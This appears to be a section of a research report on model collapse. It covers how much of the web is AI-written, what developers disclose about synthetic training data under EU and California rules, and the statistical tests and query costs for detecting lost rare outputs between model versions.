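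Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study something closer to the web. In every round, new human data and new model output arrive together, the archive keeps everything, and the next model trains on all of it. Let $\alpha$ be the human share of the new data. Suppose that with purely human data, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one shrinks in proportion to $n^{-p}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $p$ now stands for the speed of learning. With contamination, the distance after $t$ rounds is at most proportional to

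$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p = \alpha$.

Contamination doesn't slow the guaranteed rate of learning if the human share $\alpha$ is above $p$. If $\alpha$ is below $p$, the model still improves, but the guarantee can become very weak. For example, when $p$ is 0.5, a common value in classical statistics, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, but about 1,000 times as many if the human share is 10 percent.

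This guarantee depends on fresh human data from an unchanging distribution. If a crawl always leaves out a dialect, the model converges on a distribution without it. Most of the distances the theorem covers are also insensitive to small tails. For example, a model that loses content making up 0.01 percent of human text moves only 0.0001 from the true distribution in total variation.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, object to an earlier guarantee because it used Euclidean distance. Two distributions over 10,000 outcomes, each spread evenly over a different half, have no outcomes in common, but their Euclidean distance is only 0.02. A model could therefore seem close to human text while sharing none of its content. Fisher-Rao distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, puts the two distributions at the maximum distance however many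 outcomes there are.

With this stricter measure, the guarantee requires far more human data. If the rarest outcome has probability $\delta$ and the developer samples at temperature 1, the training set needs more than $2/\delta^2$ human items for every synthetic one. If $\delta$ is one in 10,000, that is over 200 million human items per synthetic item, which no realistic training set could contain.

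But a ratio that guarantees stability may be much higher than the ratio that stability needs. At temperature 1 and with perfect learning, the equation that Marchi and colleagues start from reduces to

$$\dot{\theta} = \mu(\theta_0 - \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's distribution, $\theta_0$ is the human one and $\mu$ is the number of human items per synthetic item. This converges to the human distribution for any positive $\mu$. Imperfect learning and lower temperatures make the problem harder, but a developer that falls short of the 200 million has only lost this particular guarantee.

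These theoretical models treat outcomes as separate entries in a list, but a language model can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen because it has learned from similar ones. The theory may therefore exaggerate how quickly the tail disappears, and it can't be used to estimate by how much.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that one in ten web pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. According to InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), Pew randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl collections made between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran all 490,000 pages through an open detection model from Pangram and counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored at least 0.2.

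For a sample of 10,000 pages, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.6 percentage points. The detector's own errors are harder to bound. Pew checked 62,370 pages with Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. This is only partly reassuring, because both detectors come from Pangram and may make the same mistakes.

The older pages provide a better check. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, the detector flagged at most about 1 percent of pages in each of the four main domain types before ChatGPT's launch. Most of those were presumably false alarms. If that rate has stayed the same, false alarms account for at most about one of the ten percentage points. Any AI text the detector misses would make the true share higher.

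Some news reports gave a much higher figure from the same study, 35 percent, which covers only pages with a detectable publication date after ChatGPT's launch. These pages made up 10 to 15 percent of each sample, and Pew warns that they aren't a random selection of the web. Search Engine Journal also cites an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI mainly wrote 49.9 percent of new English-language articles in early 2026.

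Pew's 10 percent is also well below the 24 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026 from the same archive. The gap may be partly because Pew counted only substantial editing and Visokay and colleagues corrected for detection errors.

A developer's training data can contain a smaller share of model-written text than either figure. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.35 percent of .com pages but about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Developers can also keep using crawls from before ChatGPT's launch, which contain very little model-written text. But those crawls don't include new slang or human writing about recent events, so contamination may affect the tail of recent material more than that of older material.

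### Tests with synthetic pretraining data

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of natural and synthetic text in large-scale pretraining. Mixing model-rephrased text with natural text reduced the error on held-out text significantly faster, with no degradation at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model often made performance worse, especially when the total amount of data was small. One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps the facts and topics of its human original, whereas a model writing from scratch returns to content to which it already assigns high probability.

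This is good evidence against the idea that any synthetic data ruins a large model. But it covers only one round of training and measures average error, so it can't show whether rare content would survive several rounds.

Developers can also check synthetic data before they use it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, 2025) tested this on computing matrix eigenvalues and summarizing news. Models trained on unchecked output collapsed on both tasks, but even imperfect verifiers could prevent this. The filters that Song and colleagues tried on code didn't prevent the decline. A verifier needs information that the generator lacks, such as the correct answer to a calculation. It can only reject what the model has produced, so it can't restore a rare answer that the model no longer gives.

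According to Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, carefully curated synthetic data is increasingly popular in industry. The article cites reports that OpenAI used its o1 model to generate training data for a later model. Those reports are second-hand, but OpenAI's own account of the goblin habit confirms that the company has reused model outputs for fine-tuning.

### What rising test scores can show

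The amount of AI text on the web has grown quickly since early 2023. Over the same period, each generation of frontier models has generally scored higher than the last on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning. If synthetic text were causing broad degradation that outweighed other improvements, these scores should have stalled or fallen.

We can't tell from the scores how good the models would have been with cleaner data. Developers have also increased computing power and improved post-training, and those gains could hide a smaller loss. Strong model collapse is especially hard to rule out from scores, because its predicted effect is diminishing returns from more data, and scores can keep rising for other reasons.

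Such tests mostly don't measure the tail of the distribution. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, and a model that always reaches it by the same route gets full marks. A model could lose regional vocabulary, obscure local history or unusual ways of telling a story without scoring lower.

### Those who see an overstated threat and those who see slow loss

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic experiments. They point out that frontier developers use more computing power, better data and larger datasets with each generation. Meta, for example, trained successive generations of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. They still expect some loss in the tail of the distribution, so they want researchers to focus less on catastrophic scenarios and more on the loss of diversity that is already happening.

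Xie and Hu are more pessimistic, writing in their survey that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. Whether the first claim is true depends heavily on the definition of collapse. The last is too strong for a developer that has kept its older human data, since it can train a new model on that data.

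The evidence for a gradual loss of diversity is stronger. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Briesch and others (2023) that added new real data to the training loop in every round. The generated text stayed largely coherent but became less diverse. A 2026 study quoted in Western Standard's *AI now writes a third of the internet's new content* also found evidence that more AI text makes the web less varied in meaning. If so, even a developer that trains only on fresh crawls would get less varied data.

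How fast rare content disappears depends on how much rare human text developers put into each new training mixture. Quality filters could make the problem worse if they wrongly reject unusual writing as bad writing, even when the developer adds no synthetic data.

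## What do developers disclose about synthetic training data?

How fast a model loses rare content depends partly on how much human text was in its training mixture, and developers of the leading closed models publish very little about their mixtures. Public sources often show that a developer used synthetic data, but usually not how much or at what stage of training.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

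Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency, worth one point each. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Their mean score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

The two averages aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, and only seven prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. A company that prepares its own report can score points by releasing information that outsiders couldn't have found.

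Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies that appear in both editions scored lower in the second, and some stopped disclosing facts they had given before. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

Four of the indicators bear on model collapse:

| Indicator | What the company has to disclose | Met by | Not met by |
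|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data sources | The top five sources of synthetic data, by volume | IBM, probably AI21 Labs | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Synthetic data purpose | The main purpose of generating the data from each of those sources | IBM, probably AI21 Labs | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Model dependencies | The models from which this model is derived | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer | Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
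| External data access | Whether a third party has direct access to the training data | IBM, possibly Writer | The other 11 companies |

These results follow from Wan and colleagues' scores for groups of indicators. The two indicators on synthetic data belong to a group of 12 about how companies acquire data. IBM met all 12, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. AI21 Labs met 11, and the one it missed was probably licensed data sources, which only IBM disclosed. OpenAI met one, so it can't have met both indicators on synthetic data. The other companies met between two and seven, so their results on these two can't be determined from the group scores.

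An outsider could learn little about collapse even from a company with full marks. A company can earn both points on synthetic data by listing its largest sources and the purpose of each, without disclosing the amount of synthetic data or its share of the training set. The indicator on model dependencies is more useful because it covers the teacher models used in distillation, so an outsider could begin to trace which models learned from which.

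The scores are for models that companies chose as their flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The latest edition on the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is from December 2025. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data in the 2026 edition because EU law now requires them to publish a summary of that data.

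### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of each model's training content. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. This requirement already applies to models that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to penalise missing or inadequate summaries since 2 August 2026.

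Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes the template for these summaries. For each type of content, such as text or images, the provider ticks one of three size bands. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider then answers yes or no for each kind of source: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, its own web crawling, user data and synthetic data. It also gives the date it stopped acquiring data and, for data it crawled itself, the period of collection.

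The section on synthetic data covers material that the provider generated, or had others generate, to train the model. A provider that reports using such material also names the models that produced it, but doesn't have to say how much there was.

Model-written text that a provider unknowingly collects from the web falls outside this section. It counts as crawled data or as part of a public dataset, and no field records how much of that text came from a model. A provider could truthfully answer "no" when asked about synthetic data, even after training on a recent web crawl with many AI-written pages.

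The size bands can't fill this gap because they cover all the training text together. They are also very wide. Maynard found Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3 in the same top band, although SmolLM3 is an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

Suppose two developers each train on 20 trillion tokens, but synthetic data makes up 0.1 percent of the first developer's tokens and 10 percent of the second's. Both would tick the same size band and the same box for synthetic data. In the simplified version of strong model collapse, the error that more data can't remove grows with the square of the synthetic share, so it would be 10,000 times larger for the second developer if their synthetic sources were equally inaccurate.

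### How many summaries exist?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries, 38 of which the lab had graded. The lab considered summaries missing for another 20 models, not counting those with a deadline in 2027.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness, and also scores its individual sections. It based the assessment on the text of the AI Act and the official explanatory note, and published its method in a peer-reviewed article. Most summaries in August got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab explains that they contain some information but lack detail and give readers little to act on. Its main concern is whether people can enforce their rights,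 including copyright, so even a top grade for usefulness doesn't mean the summary would help someone looking for collapse.

Maynard had found far fewer summaries by July 2026. They covered 11 models from seven providers, and none came from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Timing explains part of the gap, because the lab reports that many more providers published summaries as enforcement began.

Some summaries were also very hard to find. There is no central register, and the lab found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages only by accident. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

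Maynard suggests that most of the absent companies were relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That can't explain the absence of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The lab later found a summary for it, so either Anthropic published it late or Maynard missed it.

The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries by autumn 2026, and the lab had graded 64 of them. The number of missing summaries had also risen, to 46. The lab counts a summary as missing if it considers one mandatory for a model and can't find it, and it describes these judgements as preliminary. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, but the list now also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

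### OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and more open developers

The next table compares the two assessments. The second column shows how many data acquisition indicators each company met in the 2025 index. The third shows the lab's grades for a more recent model, with transparency first and usefulness second.

| Developer | Data acquisition indicators met, out of 12 | Grades for the EU summary |
|---|---|---|
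| OpenAI | 1 (o3) | C+ and D+ (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | 4 (Gemini 2.5) | C+ and C (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 3 (Claude 4) | C and D+ (Claude Opus 5) |
| IBM | 12 (Granite 3.3) | No summary found (Granite 4.2) |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Not scored | A and A+ (Apertus) |

The three closed developers do poorly on both measures. IBM met every data indicator in 2025, but the lab found no summary for four newer Granite models. What a company discloses about one model evidently doesn't reliably predict what it will publish about the next.

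For synthetic data, the differences in wording matter more than the grades. Maynard found no summary from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and noted that they instead described their training data in a paragraph of a model card. In his paraphrase, a typical paragraph describes a mix of public information, licensed data and "data generated by our teams". The last phrase could mean text that employees wrote, text that they had a model write, or both.

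The template's separate fields for synthetic data should remove this ambiguity, but the AI Accountability Lab found unclear language there too, of the kind it criticises in other sections. It cites Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a given date and Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content. If a provider wrote that it "may use" synthetic data, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had done so for that model.

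It is also often unclear which models a summary covers. Google published one document for a family of models, even where their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries within a family, and the lab found important differences between them. Separate summaries are much better for studying collapse, which shows up as a change from one model to the next. The lab found a summary from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab says OpenAI might not have to publish a separate one if Sol is built on Luna, but outsiders don't know whether it is.

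According to Maynard, the developers of SmolLM3 and Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, said they used no user data, commercially licensed data or web crawls of their own. A model built mainly from public datasets is easier to study because outsiders can download those datasets and test them for model-written text. They cannot do this with ChatGPT conversations or privately licensed archives. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists licensed data sources as "Not disclosed".

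OpenAI's post about the goblin habit may be the most specific public account of a problem with reused model output. No disclosure law required the post, and answering "yes" in the synthetic data section of a disclosure wouldn't have alerted anyone to the problem.

### Web crawls and their dates

Summaries could still help an outsider estimate synthetic contamination if they identified the web pages that went into training. According to the AI Accountability Lab, most providers say they used Common Crawl but don't say which version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every few weeks or months. The version makes a large difference because collections from before ChatGPT's launch contain very little AI-written text and recent ones contain much more.

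Collection dates alone aren't enough to estimate how much AI-written web text is in a training set. Two developers could report the same dates, ending in July 2026, even if one took most of its text from crawls made before 2022 and the other relied heavily on the newest ones. The first would have little AI-written web text, while the second could have a great deal.

The lab reports that the template also has a field for the domains a provider crawled, but that no provider named specific websites there. Visokay and colleagues found that AI-written text is more common on sites with few inbound links, so an outsider who knew the domains and the number of pages from each could estimate the share of AI-written text in a developer's crawl. Filtering would still change that share before training.

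### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include when the data were collected, whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data generation. Developers may choose to explain why they needed synthetic data, but they don't have to disclose how much they used or which models generated it.

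The collection period that California's law requires is useful for studying collapse because it covers all the datasets, whereas the EU form asks for one only for data the provider crawled itself. But it doesn't show how much text was collected at each point in that period. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

### The trade-secret argument

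Developers have a serious argument for keeping these details private. A competitor that knew the composition of a training set, including its generated data, could copy choices that took many expensive experiments to find. In the 2025 index, Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property.

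Google gave Wan and colleagues more specific reasons for withholding information. It cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it, as a reason not to disclose its training data or how it acquired that data. For computing power, it argued that someone who knew the amount of computation, the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data could work out more of Google's approach than any one of these facts would reveal.

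Wan and colleagues answer that companies evidently have a choice about what they disclose. IBM met all 34 indicators about how it built its model, including those on data and computing power. Writer, which keeps its model's weights closed, met seven of the 12 indicators on data acquisition and disclosed what the model cost. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers reward openness because they take on some of the model's risks.

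IBM's example may not apply to the largest developers. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a model near the frontier has more to lose from being copied. Besides protecting trade secrets, companies have a legal reason to stay silent. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from listing their sources, and note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one.

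The argument is also weaker for some facts than for others. A list of crawled websites could help both attackers and people preparing a lawsuit, while a statement that generated text made up between 10 and 25 percent of pretraining tokens would help them little. Competitors could still learn something from that range, especially if the developer published one for every model, but far less than from the prompts, filters and source texts used to make the data. Developers could therefore give outsiders a figure that current summaries lack while keeping most of the recipe secret.

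### The facts an outsider would need

Neither the EU nor California wrote its disclosure rules with model collapse in mind. The table lists the facts that would help an outsider assess the risk and shows whether developers have to publish them.

| Fact | Why it matters for collapse | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer used generated data | Shows only that the model was trained on synthetic data | Required | Required |
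| Synthetic share at each training stage | Helps show how exposed the model is to collapse | Not required | Not required |
| Models that generated the data | Shows whose errors and habits the model could inherit | Required | Not required |
| Filtering of generated data | Shows whether anything independent of the generator checked it | Covers illegal content, but not quality filtering | Only whether the developer cleaned or modified its data, and for what purpose |
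| AI-written share of web crawls | Measures synthetic contamination | Not required | Not required |
| Dates of web crawls | Help outsiders estimate that contamination | Collection period for the provider's own crawls | Collection period |
| Human data kept from earlier models | Helps preserve the tail | Not required | Not required |

The synthetic share has to be broken down by training stage because a single total can obscure where the synthetic text was used. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens of human text and then fine-tunes it on 10 billion synthetic tokens. Synthetic text makes up about 0.1 percent of all the training text, but 100 percent of the text in the stage that shapes the model's answers. An outsider who knew only the total share could badly underestimate how much the synthetic text affects the variety of those answers.

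Even developers may not know every fact in the table. They can count the tokens they generated, but they have to estimate how much of a web crawl is AI-written, and their detectors make mistakes too. For that row, a disclosure rule could require at most an estimate and the method behind it.

Developers write their own disclosures under both laws. Maynard points out that no independent party checks whether a "no" in an EU summary is accurate, although regulators can ask for information that the public never sees.

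## How many queries would reveal that rare outputs are disappearing?

Outsiders have to query a model to find out whether it has lost rare content, because even an accurate disclosure about its training data can't show this. The simplest approach is to give the same prompt to an older and a newer version many times and count how often each one gives a particular rare answer. This takes a great many queries. A research group could often afford them, but getting access to the older version can be harder.

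### Sample size for one rare answer

Suppose the older version gives a certain answer with probability $p$ and the newer one with probability $p(1-d)$, so that $d$ is the fraction lost. The tester collects $n$ independent answers from each version. The expected difference between the two observed shares is $pd$, and when $p$ is small its variance is approximately

$$\frac{p + p(1-d)}{n} = \frac{p(2-d)}{n}.$$

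A two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports a change when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real change 80 percent of the time (the test's power), the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting $pd$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(2-d)}{p\,d^2}.$$

If an answer appears once in 10,000 replies and its frequency then halves, a tester needs about 470,000 replies from each version of the model to detect the drop. The answer would appear about 47 times in the first sample and 24 times in the second.

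Each answer in the table costs one cent, assuming 500 tokens per answer and a price of 20 dollars per million output tokens. The table uses the exact variance for the more common answers.

| What changes | Before | After | Answers per version | Cost of both samples, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare answer halves | 0.01% | 0.005% | 470,000 | 9,400 |
| A rare answer falls by a tenth | 0.01% | 0.009% | 14.9 million | 298,000 |
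| A less rare answer halves | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 93 |
| All rare answers together fall by a tenth | 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 270 |

The price matches the promotional price OpenAI's *Changelog* lists for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much. The small GPT-6 Luna costs 50 cents per million output tokens, and at that price the test in the first row would cost about 235 dollars.

The tester also needs an extremely accurate program to recognise the rare answer. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 answers, false detections outnumber real ones by ten to one in the older sample, and the test in the first row would need about 6.7 million answers per version.

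### Pooling many rare answers

Counting many rare answers together takes far fewer queries, as the last row shows, but it doesn't show which ones disappeared. Suppose 1,000 answers, each with a probability of one in 10,000, make up 10 percent of a model's output. The total falls to 9 percent if every answer becomes 10 percent less likely, and also if 100 vanish and the other 900 don't change. If the 900 take over the probability of the 100 that vanished, the total stays at 10 percent and the test doesn't detect the loss.

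Splitting the tail into groups, such as dialects or regions, restores some of the detail. With 20 equal groups, detecting a 10 percent fall in one group takes about 300,000 answers per version. The same answers can be used to test all 20 groups, but 20 tests at the 5 percent level produce one false alarm on average when nothing has changed.

The list of rare answers also has to come from a source other than the older sample. If a tester lists the rare answers in that sample and then looks for them in the newer one, they will appear to decline even if the two models are identical. This happens because the list includes answers that came up in the older sample by chance and leaves out equally rare ones that didn't. Taking the list from a separate batch of answers or a reference work avoids this bias.

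### Benchmarks for rare content

Average scores can hide a loss of rare content, and sampling error makes it harder to detect. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are about obscure subjects and a model's accuracy on those ten falls from 60 to 30 percent, an overall score of 80 percent drops by only 0.3 points, well within the sampling error of about 2.5 points.

The way testers collect answers can also hide the loss of rare outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that audits of APIs often use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. With greedy decoding, a model that used to give one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent would score the same after a shift to 95 and 5 percent.

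In a rare-fact test, the tester asks directly about obscure people, places or events instead of waiting for them to appear in the model's output. About 2,300 questions per model version are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 40 to 36 percent. But the test measures only whether a model can produce a fact when asked. The same fact could stop appearing unprompted, and it would then disappear from any synthetic data the model generates.

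Tests in low-resource languages, which have little text online, help show where a model has gotten worse. If its answers decline in such a language but its answers to the same questions in English don't, the damage isn't general. Translated questions mainly test facts, though, so speakers of the language would also have to judge free writing for lost idioms and vocabulary.

Open-ended prompts measure the range of a model's answers without a list of correct ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models 1,000 times each to invent a job they might find appealing, and grouped answers with similar meanings. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters produced 770 distinct jobs, compared with 133 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven from DeepSeek-V3 and three from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Differences this large are easy to see with 1,000 queries. They don't show that the models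 with few answers have collapsed, because the paper compared different models, not successive versions of one, and a model can be repetitive from its first release.

### Estimating answers that haven't appeared yet

All these tests start from chosen answers or prompts. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed without knowing what is in the missing part. They call the total probability of everything absent from the sample the missing mass. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the best-known estimator goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If $n_1$ distinct answers appear exactly once among $n$ answers, the estimate is

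$$\hat{M} = \frac{n_1}{n}.$$

An answer with probability $q$ appears exactly once in $n$ queries with probability $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, which is almost the same as $q(1-q)^n$, the answer's expected contribution to the missing mass (the total probability of answers not yet seen). The fraction of answers that appear only once therefore estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. If 120 of 1,000 answers appear only once, that chance is roughly 12 percent. If the same prompt gives 6 percent with the next version of the model, the new version's answers have probably become more concentrated.

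The samples have to be the same size, because the missing mass shrinks as a sample grows. The tester also needs a fresh conversation for each answer, so that no answer depends on an earlier one. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that when each item in a sequence depends on the one before, the Good-Turing estimator is known to work only under restrictive conditions.

Li and colleagues extend the idea from missing probability to the number of missing items. Their method, KnowSum, asks a model for theorems or diseases many times, removes invented ones by checking outside databases, merges different names for the same item, and counts how many items appeared once, twice and so on. If $n_s$ items appeared exactly $s$ times, the basic estimate of how many new items would turn up in $t$ times as many further answers is

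$$t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - \dots$$

Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, so without smoothing, each item seen twice would lower the estimate by 10,000. They smooth the formula by shrinking the weights and ignoring items that appeared often. With the cutoff that worked best for most models, each item seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate and each item seen twice subtracts about 26. The estimate still depends heavily on a small number of these items.

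After 30,000 queries for 20 theorems each, GPT-3.5 had named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o had named 702, a fall of 19 percent. But the estimated total rose 12 percent, from 1,064 to 1,189. Whether a comparison between versions shows a loss or a gain in knowledge therefore depends on which figure is used.

The estimates deserve less trust than their validation suggests. Li and colleagues accurately predicted a hidden part of their data, but only for at most three times as many answers as the visible part, not 100 times. The 20 theorems in one reply also aren't independent, since a model asked for a list usually avoids repeating itself. The totals rose with a clearer prompt, a higher temperature or no cutoff on unlikely tokens, so a comparison is fair only if all three stay the same.

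Detecting collapse requires checking that the items make sense, because one-off nonsense would otherwise count as rare content and hide the loss of real rare outputs. Shumailov and colleagues' model produced more bizarre sequences as its output narrowed.

### Model Equality Testing

Model Equality Testing addresses the broader question of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues designed it for users who suspect that a provider has altered a model. It needs only text, which the tester collects by sending both systems the same prompts with the same settings.

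The test needs a measure of similarity between two texts, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both texts have the same token. They average this similarity over pairs of answers from the old sample, pairs from the new sample and mixed pairs, always comparing answers to the same prompt. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}.$$

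If the distributions are identical, pairs with one answer from each sample are on average as similar as pairs from the same sample, so the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the value after each shuffle.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They changed open models by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as generated. The test detected these changes with a median power of 77.4 percent. It also detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

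In summer 2024, they then examined 31 endpoints for four Llama models, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than one dollar. The outputs of one Perplexity endpoint were about as far from those of the original Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, and its sample answers were noticeably less varied.

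So few answers are enough because the test looks for any difference, and it is a poor instrument for the tail. For one-token answers, the formula reduces to

$$\text{MMD} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of answer $i$ in the two versions. A common answer that rises from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.0001. A rare answer that falls from 0.01 to 0.005 percent adds 40,000 times less. When rare answers disappear, the test mostly reacts to common answers taking their place, and it would react just as strongly if the common answers had merely traded places.

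A tester can learn more by reporting the three averages separately. If $\bar{k}_{\text{new,new}}$ is clearly higher than $\bar{k}_{\text{old,old}}$, the new answers resemble each other more than the old ones do, as one would expect from narrowing.

Closed models have no released weights to serve as a reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) instead uses the official API as the reference for testing services that resell access to closed models. It found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the originals on two sets of difficult questions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled. To study a model over time, the reference has to be answers saved from an earlier version.

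### Tracking log-probabilities

Where an API returns log-probabilities, a tester can detect changes with far less text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Because these values vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers average them over several requests. To compare two sets of requests, they take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average those differences across tokens. They then shuffle the requests between the two sets to judge whether the result could be due to chance.

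The method was tested on small, deliberate changes to open models, alongside Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 algebra questions. The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy score | Yearly cost of hourly tests, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.14 |
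| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 146 |

The algebra questions worked well partly because Chauvin and colleagues compared accuracy question by question. An overall average would not have shown gains and losses that cancelled out.

More than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes, almost all in open models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. These detections couldn't be verified without confirmation from the providers.

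Successive releases of a commercial model differ in so many ways that a method this sensitive will almost always detect a change. It is more useful for checking that a snapshot stays the same over the days or weeks a tester takes to collect hundreds of thousands of answers from it.

Log-probabilities could also replace most of those answers. If an API returned them for any text the tester supplied, a few queries would give the probability of a short rare answer. But the APIs in the study returned only the top five to 20 candidates, which usually won't include an answer with a probability of one in 10,000. Some comparisons would still take many queries even with complete probabilities. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues used complete probabilities to estimate distances between distributions of ten-token texts, and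 still generated about 10,000 to 20,000 texts for each setting they compared.

### API settings that get in the way

Many APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities.

GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, which removes another way to save money. If a prompt has two possible one-token answers and one has a probability of one in 10,000, raising the temperature to 2 would make that answer appear about once in 100 replies. The tester could then detect a halving of its original probability with about 16,000 answers per version instead of 470,000. This works only for very short answers, because high temperatures make longer text incoherent. In a small open model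 given one prompt, Arnold and colleagues found a shift to disordered text at a temperature of only about 0.5.

Fixed temperatures also block a test that uses few tokens and works without log-probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two stop appearing. They found such prompts on 78 percent of 131 endpoints. The test failed on two endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning (the text it generates before its answer), which included the first token.

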